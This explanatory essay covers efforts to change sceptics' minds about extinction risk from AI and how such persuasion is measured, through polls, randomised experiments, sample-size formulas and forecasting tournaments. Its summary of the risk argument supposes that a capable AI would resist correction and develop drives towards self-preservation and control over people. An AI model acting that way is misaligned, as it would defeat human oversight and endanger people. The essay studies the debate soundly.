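# Changing sceptics' minds about extinction risk from AI, and how such changes are measured

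## The claim, its sceptics, and what changing a mind can mean

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction. Many surveys ask about a broader outcome that also includes a permanent and severe loss of power by people who survive. The probability a person assigns to such a catastrophe is called p(doom). Published values span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher.

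Sceptics think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible, far off or not worth the attention. Campaigners and some AI researchers have tried for years to convince them, with far more publicity since 2023. They have used essays, videos, debates, briefings for politicians and long private conversations, and sometimes they or independent researchers have measured the results. Those measurements concern only persuasion, because a message can raise belief in a claim whether or not the claim is true.

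### The argument and the main replies

The argument usually starts from the expectation that developers will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own and outdo people at nearly everything useful for achieving them. Nobody yet has a reliable method for giving such a system goals compatible with human welfare. Developers make a modern system by repeatedly modifying a random one until it behaves as they want, rather than by assembling it part by part. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected ten arguments for the risk, points out that developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. Competition also discourages caution, since a company or country that stops to be careful may lose to one that does not. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources (researchers call this instrumental convergence), so a capable system with the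 wrong goals would have reason to resist correction. AI would then have roughly the power over people that people now have over other species, and people might not survive.

Sceptics have replies to nearly every step of the argument, and AI Impacts lists a number of them. One is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for people. Another is that intelligence is only one source of power, since elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not come to dominate them. Companies are more competent than any individual, yet people mostly keep them in check, and people already own software that makes many decisions far better than they do without losing control of anything. Domination also need not end in extinction, since powerful countries do not generally wipe out weaker ones and most colonies eventually gained independence. A reader who commented under the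 list found these replies too weak and added that current models learn from human writing, so they already have a fairly sophisticated grasp of human motives. Advocates usually answer that a system can understand what people want without caring about it.

Refuting one of the ten arguments does not refute them all. Someone who is sure that AI will remain an obedient tool has an answer to the argument above, but not to the argument that obedient AI will help people develop other catastrophic technologies and give more people access to them. But AI Impacts warns that several of the ten describe the same route to the same disaster in different words, so nobody should count them as ten independent pieces of evidence. A sceptic who is unmoved by one argument may still respond to another, so a study that tests only one does not measure how sceptics respond to the rest.

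### The CAIS statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. The statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

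The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ted Lieu, a sitting US congressman. The launch post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, noted that no Meta executives had signed. CAIS explained in the preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make the number of worried experts common knowledge. The launch post gave the aim as bringing the subject into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can air in public without seeming extreme.

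The statement that hundreds of people signed is also short enough to use in a questionnaire. Respondents need no technical background to answer it, agreeing doesn't commit them to any particular law, and the fixed wording lets pollsters compare samples. Within days, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,407 people on 2 and 3 June and estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The 2026 polls described below used differently worded questions, so their figures can't be compared directly with that 59%.

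The CAIS statement is a rather crude survey question. It concerns priorities and doesn't mention how likely extinction is, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sincerely agree with it because the stakes are enormous. Someone else can think AI quite dangerous and still disagree because other problems seem more pressing, a reason some people gave in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Respondents can also agree without having to say which other priority should get less.

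### The audiences

The general public is the largest audience and, at least in 2023, had given the matter little thought. Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of US adults worried about AI's negative effects "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives. Liberals and conservatives have since diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share of American liberals with that concern at 42% in 2023 and 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

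AI experts know the technology without necessarily knowing the argument. Among the 111 whom Field surveyed, beliefs fell into two clusters. One treats AI as a controllable tool that its owners can switch off, and the other treats future AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Individual experts are less tidy than the clusters. In the sample 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. (Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those who did may care more about the subject than their colleagues do.)

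Legislators are few and short of time, and they can act directly. Some needed no persuading. Lieu signed in 2023, and by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was calling senators to a briefing on the dangers, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

A different group of sceptics puts present harms first. They may think AI is already very harmful, through effects such as misinformation, discrimination and lost work, and object that a disaster they consider speculative draws attention away from these problems. Proof that AI is powerful may not bring them closer to the campaigners' view. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), responded to them in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, insisting that governments and industry must confront the immediate risks and the threat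 to human existence together.

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and oppose slowing it down for safety. Their most visible group is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 around Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos". Its goal is rapid technological progress. Accelerationists can concede some risk of extinction and still believe that delay would do more harm, so a higher p(doom) may not change their politics. Field also lists "accelerationist", like "doomer", among the names that people in this debate call each other, which is a reason to be careful about deciding who belongs to the group.

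### Five outcomes

A claim to have changed someone's mind may refer to a change in any of five things. Belief is how likely she thinks extinction from AI is, whether she gives a probability, often called p(doom), or a rougher answer. Concern is how much the prospect troubles her. Salience is how important she considers the issue compared with others. Policy support is whether she approves of a measure such as safety standards or a pause in development. Action is what she does about the issue, such as signing a petition, calling a representative's office or voting on it.

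Ruth, an invented example, runs a hardware shop. If a pollster had asked her for the probability of extinction from AI, she would have said 1%. After reading a long article from her nephew, she would say 10%. She would now call herself somewhat concerned, but by the weekend she has stopped thinking about it, and in November she votes on the cost of living, as she always meant to. She still favours safety standards for AI companies, as she did before reading the article, because she favours them for ladders and power tools. She signs the petition at the foot of the page, which takes a minute, but does not phone her congressman.

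Different measures would give different but accurate accounts of how Ruth changed her mind. A researcher who recorded her p(doom) would report a tenfold rise, one who recorded her support for safety standards would report no effect, and a campaigner counting signatures would count her as a convert.

American polls from 2026 suggest that many people are like her. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Roughly nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of the whole sample, did not name AI as a top issue.

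However, how important voters say AI is depends heavily on the question. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 8 to 12 October in which 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, against 85% for the economy. Respondents limited to two issues have to leave out others that they could include in a longer list. There was also a lot of AI news that autumn, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. Voters who name AI may also be thinking of jobs or a local data centre rather than extinction.

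Belief is just as sensitive to wording. When Rethink Priorities asked in June 2023 for a percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the mean 26%, although the most common answer was about 1% and about 13% of people said zero. In its previous survey, which offered verbal options, 66% had called extinction "not at all likely". Daily worry about AI hardly changed between April and June, so the new answer format is a likelier cause of the difference than a sudden change in belief. Experts' public forecasts have a similar problem, because they refer to different events. Axios gives Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction.

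Concern tends to run higher than belief, since a person can be uneasy about something that she thinks improbable, as plenty of air passengers are. Three American polls from September and October 2026 show how far the figure can travel:

- 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll that The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports.
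- 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, if one adds up the answers to a Politico poll in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).
- 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A campaigner who wants a large number and a sceptic who wants a small one can both find it here without misquoting anybody.

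Support for a policy can be more or less common than concern about the risk. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, while 25% said that the threat to survival concerned them little or not at all. At least 11% of adults must therefore be in both groups. A pause had less support. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted one, although 63% saw a moderate risk or worse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) suggests a likely reason. Most of its respondents feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries, so they wanted development slowed and very few wanted it stopped. Rethink Priorities had warned in 2023 that people who agreed with the CAIS statement might not support specific policies, and that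 some people would support the policies without agreeing with the statement.

Action is the outcome that some campaigners care about most, but polls are worst at capturing it, because they can record only what people say they have done or would do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) assumes that adequate safeguards will require at least part of the public to demand them, and argues that talking to people directly about existential risk will not build such a movement. If that is right, a message could raise p(doom) across a whole country and still lead very few people to act.

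### An information gap or a false alarm

Campaigners tend to see the sceptic as someone who has not yet heard the case. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, Vincent quotes Hendrycks as saying the statement was released because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Field's survey gives this view some support. Only 21% of the experts he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about AI read about it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in AI safety. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could fairly say that they have an information gap too.

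Other sceptics have heard the case and regard it as alarmism, or as a distraction that suits AI companies. On the day the CAIS statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy. That suspicion has lasted. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", with Anthropic's initial public offering expected within weeks. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

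The two camps would therefore judge a campaign that doubles the average p(doom) in opposite ways. If the danger is real and people have not heard of it, the campaign has informed them, but if the danger is imaginary, it has frightened them for nothing and perhaps deprived them of a useful technology. Field thinks that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, but grants that undue alarm could also do damage.

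## How to test whether a message changed minds

Ruth's answer rose from 1% to 10% after she read her nephew's article, but the article moved her by nine points only if she would otherwise have still said 1%. She might have heard a radio programme about AI in the same week, or the pollster's first question might have made her think more about the risk. Measuring the article's effect would require knowing what she would have said on the same day without reading it, which nobody can observe.

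People are poor judges of whether a message has persuaded them. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2019) illustrates this with a Thanksgiving dinner at which an uncle argues for a wall on the Mexican border and infuriates his progressive relative. Coppock imagines the same dinner with and without the uncle, and asks the relative the same questions over dessert each time. In his invented results, on a scale of 1 to 100, the uncle's presence lowers the relative's support for the wall from 2 to 1 and liking for the uncle from 90 to 8, but raises support for other border security measures from 20 to 25. The relative would say that the uncle hadn't been persuasive at all, despite having become more supportive of those other measures.

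### Random assignment

An experimenter can't run the same evening twice for one person, but she can come close with a large group. She recruits people first and then lets chance decide who reads the message. If the groups are large enough, they will contain about the same mix of ages, politics and earlier beliefs, and the same news will reach both. The people who did not read the message (the control group) then show roughly what the readers would have said without it. The treatment effect is a difference in means:

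treatment effect = mean answer in the treatment group − mean answer in the control group

Suppose that 2,000 people give an average p(doom) of 15%. Half then read an essay on extinction risk, while the other half, the control group, read something irrelevant. A week later, the average is 21% among the essay's readers and 18% in the control group, so the treatment effect is 3 points. A campaigner who had surveyed only the essay's readers would have claimed 6 points, crediting the essay with the 3-point rise that also occurred in the control group.

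Even careful researchers publish before-and-after figures without a control group. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans about a policy, showed them a message in favour of it and asked again. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. They randomised whether the label on the message named an AI, a human expert or nobody, so the comparison between labels is sound. But everyone read a message, so some of the 9.74-point rise may have come from answering the same question twice.

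The result can also depend on what the control group sees. Usually this is a placebo message, a text or video of similar form on an irrelevant subject, so that both groups spend their time in much the same way. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, four messages all raised people's intention to follow health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. A campaigner testing a new argument about AI could get the same pair of results, and would have to say whether he was testing the argument or just the effect of raising the subject.

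### Who takes part and who stays

People usually choose whether to attend a campaign event. If a campaigner shows a film about AI risk and 80% of the audience leave worried, most of them may have arrived worried, since people who find the subject silly are less likely to come. Comparing the audience with people who stayed at home doesn't help, because the two groups differed before the film began. Researchers can avoid this problem by recruiting people before they know the subject and then randomly assigning who sees the film. They must also count everyone in their assigned group, even those who stopped watching after two minutes.

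Random assignment makes the two groups similar to each other, but both can still differ from the country's population. Coppock has run the same experiment on paid online workers and on Washington policy professionals, and neither sample represents Americans in general.

People also drop out, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 people watch an alarming video. Half put the chance of extinction at 5% and half at 25%, so the average is 15%. If 20 of the less worried half get bored and leave, the average among the remaining 80 is 17.5%. The video appears to have raised p(doom) by 2.5 points, even though nobody changed their mind.

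Giving the comparison group a placebo as long as the message helps, because boredom can then make people drop out of both groups. Researchers can also report how many people each group lost and check whether those who left had different starting views. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports such checks for an experiment on attitudes to immigration. The experiment began with 5,198 people, some of whom watched an unrelated video as a placebo, and 3,412 answered again five weeks later. Losing a third of the sample need not ruin a comparison if both groups lose similar people, but readers can't tell whether they did from the final number alone.

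### Answers that please the questioner

Someone who has just read 2,000 words on how AI might kill everyone can guess what the researcher hopes to hear, and may say it without having changed her mind. This is called a demand effect. Researchers try to prevent it by disguising their purpose. Gallegos and colleagues told participants only that they were taking part in a public opinion survey, and other researchers hide the important question among irrelevant ones.

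Demand effects seem to be smaller than one would expect in anonymous online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this made no difference to the results. Offering some participants money to answer as the hypothesis predicted worked only some of the time. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports the same conclusion from 2,254 people.

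*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, attributes to a researcher named Sood the objection that participants can't try to please a researcher whose instructions they haven't read. If he is right, the finding is less reassuring than it looks, because people who skip the instructions probably skim the message too, and the experiment will then understate the message's effect on attentive readers.

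Researchers who still worry about demand effects can measure them. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes inducing these effects on purpose and using the size of the response to bound how much they could distort an ordinary experiment. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that their potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

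That reassurance does not extend to talks and conversations. Mummolo and Peterson point out that in laboratory studies the main source of demand effects is the subtle cues researchers give off in person, and an online form removes them. Those cues return when a speaker asks for a show of hands after his own talk, or when a friend asks whether he has convinced you. It is better for someone else to ask, preferably later and in writing.

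### Noise, fading and action

Probability answers are noisy. When Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage in June 2023, the most common answer was about 1% but the mean was 26%, so the mean depends heavily on people far above the typical answer. In a group of 100, three people who type 90 when they mean 9 raise the mean by about 2.4 points. Others may write 50% because they have no idea. Larger samples help, and so does asking each person the same question before they see the message. Researchers should also report the median next to the mean, and decide early whether to measure change in percentage points or as a ratio. Moves from 1% to 4% and from 50% to 53% are both three points, but the first is a much larger change of view.

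Effects also fade. In the immigration experiment, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by 0.363 on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.206 five weeks later. Keeping a bit more than half of the effect is a respectable result, but measuring only on the first day would have considerably overstated the lasting change. Researchers can avoid this error by surveying both groups again after a delay.

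Telling a pollster that AI might end humanity also doesn't commit a person to anything, and even signing a petition takes only a minute. Researchers can get closer to measuring action by giving people the chance to donate part of their survey fee to a campaign or write to a representative, then comparing how many in each group do so. Election researchers can sometimes avoid self-reports altogether. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) includes experiments that randomly assigned campaign contact to whole voting precincts and used vote counts to measure the outcome. The average effect on vote share in those experiments was −0.02 percentage points.

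### Naming the outcome in advance

A study that measures five outcomes in four audiences gives researchers 20 chances to find an effect. If the message has no effect and the 20 tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The researchers may then report in good faith that the message works on, say, the policy views of conservatives. They can guard against this by pre-registering the study, which means publishing their main outcome, whom they will exclude and how they will analyse the answers before they collect any data.

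Repeating the study is another safeguard. One of the COVID-19 messages appeared to work better than the standard public health message, but the effect disappeared when the researchers ran a nearly identical study about two weeks later. They thought the first result might have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic might have hardened between the two studies. Either explanation could apply to a message about AI tested during a busy month for AI news.

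Researchers and campaigns are also more likely to publish their successes than their failures. Kalla and Broockman learned of at least five further experiments that had found no effect and that nobody had written up. Anyone who reads that a campaign's video raised concern about AI might ask how many other videos the campaign tested.

### How many people it takes

Small effects require large samples. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

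n per group = 15.7 × SD² / effect²

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their mean. The constant 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% threshold. If answers about p(doom) have a standard deviation of 25 points, a reasonable assumption when they are scattered over much of the scale, detecting an effect of 3 points takes 15.7 × 625 / 9, or about 1,090 people per group. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many, about 4,360 per group. If a third of the participants will drop out before the follow-up, the study has to start with about 1,640 per group to end with 1,090.

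Asking the question before the message as well as after it sharply reduces the number of people needed, because much of the spread in answers comes from differences that existed beforehand. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 0.36, and 1,090 becomes about 390. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tried both designs on 13,163 people and found that asking twice slightly reduced the measured effects. They still recommend it in most cases because the gain in precision usually outweighs this loss.

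Many claims about persuasion are simple counts, such as 8 people out of 20 who said that they had changed their minds. A count like that needs an interval to show how much of it could be luck. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers. If p is the observed proportion, n the number of people and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

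For 8 out of 20 people, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 22% to 61%. For 5 out of 5, it runs from 57% to 100%, whereas the simpler formula in many textbooks gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval accounts only for chance, not for an audience that came because it already agreed or for guests who were being polite to the speaker.

### What other persuasion research leads one to expect

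Persuasive messages usually have small effects. In a later draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) puts the usual effect of an opinion piece, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding at about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. About a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. If p(doom) answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed above, the usual effect would be about 2.5 points, so a claim that one article doubled or tripled the average p(doom) deserves scepticism.

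*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale and that the effect lasted at least a month. One of the pieces was a 1,000-word case for a flat tax by Senator Rand Paul. Among online workers, it moved Republicans by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among policy professionals, the shifts were 0.52 and 0.29. The last figure could be due to chance, but all four shifts were towards Paul's position. Coppock argues in a book that people on opposite sides of an issue, though they start far apart, generally respond to the same information in the same direction and by roughly similar amounts. None of the experiments in the book found a backlash, in which an argument makes its opponents more opposed, so campaigners who avoid sceptics for fear of this are probably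 too cautious.

Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which tell people which side supports what. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill tends to raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and President Trump's talk of a hoax could both act as such cues, so an experiment whose message mentions either man does not test the argument alone.

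Real campaigns find it much harder to change minds than experimenters do. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, advertising and doorstep visits with nine of their own, and their best estimate of the effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections is zero. They estimate that campaign contact within two months of election day persuades about one voter in 800. Earlier contact can look effective if researchers measure it immediately. One television campaign had an effect of 5.4 points at first, but about zero when measured later. The average effect was about 3 points on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Extinction risk from AI probably resembled a ballot measure in 2023, but liberals and conservatives have since moved apart on it, and persuasion may become harder if the issue becomes partisan.

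Experiments also tend to guarantee an audience, whereas campaigns have to pay for one. Chen and colleagues distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Their chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate, but only because people in the study had agreed to talk to it. Similarly, an essay that persuades paid participants may not be one that anybody else would read to the end.

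Experience doesn't seem to help campaigners choose persuasive messages. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 real political messages on 21 issues and then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance, and highly experienced practitioners did no better than the rest. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a smaller study with seven messages, academics and practitioners made better forecasts than laypeople, although all three groups expected larger effects than the messages had.

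General theories are not much more help than instinct. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on over 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. They had access to every experiment on the testing company's platform, so failed advertisements could not have been left out. The average advertisement moved vote choice by between 0.8 and 2.3 points, depending on the type of race and the year. Advertisements were often 50% more or less effective than average, but common ideas about tone, emotion or messenger did little to predict which ones would do better, and features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. A campaigner who wants to know which of two messages about AI works better will usually have to test them.

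### Understanding, accuracy and the other side

A message can raise readers' p(doom) because they followed the argument or because they misunderstood it. If a study measures only p(doom), someone who comes away believing scientists have proved that AI will kill everyone by 2030 counts as a success. Researchers therefore need separate questions about what the message claimed, ideally including points that a frightened reader would get wrong. These questions can also identify readers who understood the argument but still put the risk at 1%.

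Readers are poorly placed to judge a message's accuracy. Gallegos and colleagues usefully asked participants how accurate they found the message, but the researchers had already corrected factual errors in the text. Someone who knows the subject has to do the same for messages about extinction. Readers' approval of a message can't replace either their accuracy ratings or this expert check. It is also a weak guide to persuasion, since *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that readers can admire a message without changing their attitudes.

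An experiment that tests a message arguing for the risk should also test a sceptical one. Suppose that an alarming essay raises p(doom) by 3 points and a sceptical essay of the same length lowers it by 3. Together, these results would suggest that people lean a little towards whatever they have just read. The first result alone would look like evidence that people accept the case for the risk once they hear it. Similarly, the meta-analysis *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* found that evidence that a policy fails reduces support for it about as much as evidence that it works increases support.

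A good design would have one group read an alarming essay, a second read a sceptical one, a third read both, and a fourth read a placebo. The group that reads both is most like the public, because anyone who follows the news about AI will hear from both sides. Campaigners have little reason to pay for such a study, since it might show that their opponents' essay works better.

### A checklist for claims of persuasion

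- What would these people have said without the message, and how does anyone know?
- Did chance decide who received it, and what did the others receive?
- How many people started, how many finished, and did both groups lose the same kinds of people?
- Who asked the questions, and could people tell which answer would please?
- Did belief, concern, salience, policy support or action change, and had the researchers named that outcome in advance?
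- How large was the effect, and how wide is the interval around it?
- How long afterwards did anyone check?
- Was the message accurate, did people understand it, and how well did a sceptical message do?

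## Why sceptics disagree: surveys and long structured arguments

The obvious way to decide which objections a message for sceptics should answer is to ask sceptics why they disagree. Rethink Priorities did this in 2023, after estimating from its June poll that 26% of US adults disagreed with the CAIS statement. It showed the statement to 1,101 other Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. Of these, 342 disagreed with the statement.

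One researcher sorted their explanations into themes, and a second reviewed the results and coded the answers again. They coded what people had written rather than what it might imply, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction. An answer could be assigned to several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
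| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of harm, for example because it is not sentient | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

Many people may have been reacting to the statement's wording. A large number objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43% said other priorities mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. Rethink Priorities found this difference while exploring the data and wants a larger study to confirm it.

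People who said "not yet" often treated the weakness of current AI as enough reason not to worry about future AI. One complained that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. They were judging the AI of 2023 and might answer differently now.

Advocates often have replies ready for people who think that a computer can only follow its program, or that it can't hurt anyone without a body. But only 8.8% of those who disagreed mentioned human control, and two people mentioned the lack of a body, so a leaflet devoted to these points would not address the reasons most of them gave. People don't write down everything they believe in a short survey answer, though, and more might have agreed with these objections if the survey had listed them.

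Stated reasons may also be rationalisations, as Rethink Priorities warns. Someone who dislikes alarmism might mention climate change only because the form asked for a reason, and answering that point would then not change his mind. Someone with three good reasons might also keep his opinion after losing one. The percentages are also a poor guide to American sceptics in general, because the sample was young (those who disagreed were 34 on average) and the researchers did not weight it to match the population.

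### Do experts just need to learn the concepts?

Field asked people whether they agreed with specific objections to arguments for extinction risk. He used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 interviews in which AI researchers had responded to such arguments, then turned the leading ones into nine statements. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of those who replied, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

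He also asked how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. (He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Experts who knew the safety concepts were generally less sceptical. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

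Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If he is right, campaigners could make experts more concerned by teaching them the concepts. However, his correlations are weak evidence for his explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who are already concerned read more of the research.

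About ten safety researchers, 9% of the sample, may account for much of the remaining correlation. They rejected the claim that the risks are overstated far more strongly than the other respondents did, and they presumably knew the concepts far better. If they rated their familiarity two points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, and answers on that scale had a standard deviation of 1.3, this difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19. In that case, learning the concepts could have had no effect on anyone else's views.

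People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Other respondents understood what they had read but thought the reasoning was bad, so defining the terms would not help them. One objected that the author had extrapolated naively from a graph, and another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

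Field tested whether reading a short text changed people's concern. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but he found no clear effect.

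The experiment was too small to show much. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, he could have reliably detected a difference of about one point on his five-point scale, or perhaps 0.6 points after allowing for people's earlier answers. The usual effect of a persuasive message would be only about 0.12 points here, so the readings could have worked as well as persuasive messages usually do without the experiment detecting it.

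### Four months of argument

Short readings are a weak test because both sceptics and advocates can say that the sceptic needed more time to consider the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, gave both sides much longer in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half of the 169 participants were experts in fields relevant to human survival, and the others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future.

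*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month, four-stage tournament in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that they competed in teams for cash prizes, so they had good reason to listen to one another.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants' views converged very little after they exchanged millions of words, and that they disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) puts the median AI expert's forecast of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster's at 0.38%. For the broader category of catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

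Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had not met the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another said that his team talked less as the months went by.

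### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute responded in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and nine of these were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were mainly AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them.

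The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which machines rule but billions of people live comfortably would not count.

Participants received an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how AI could transform the world, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's position. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant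 spent 31.

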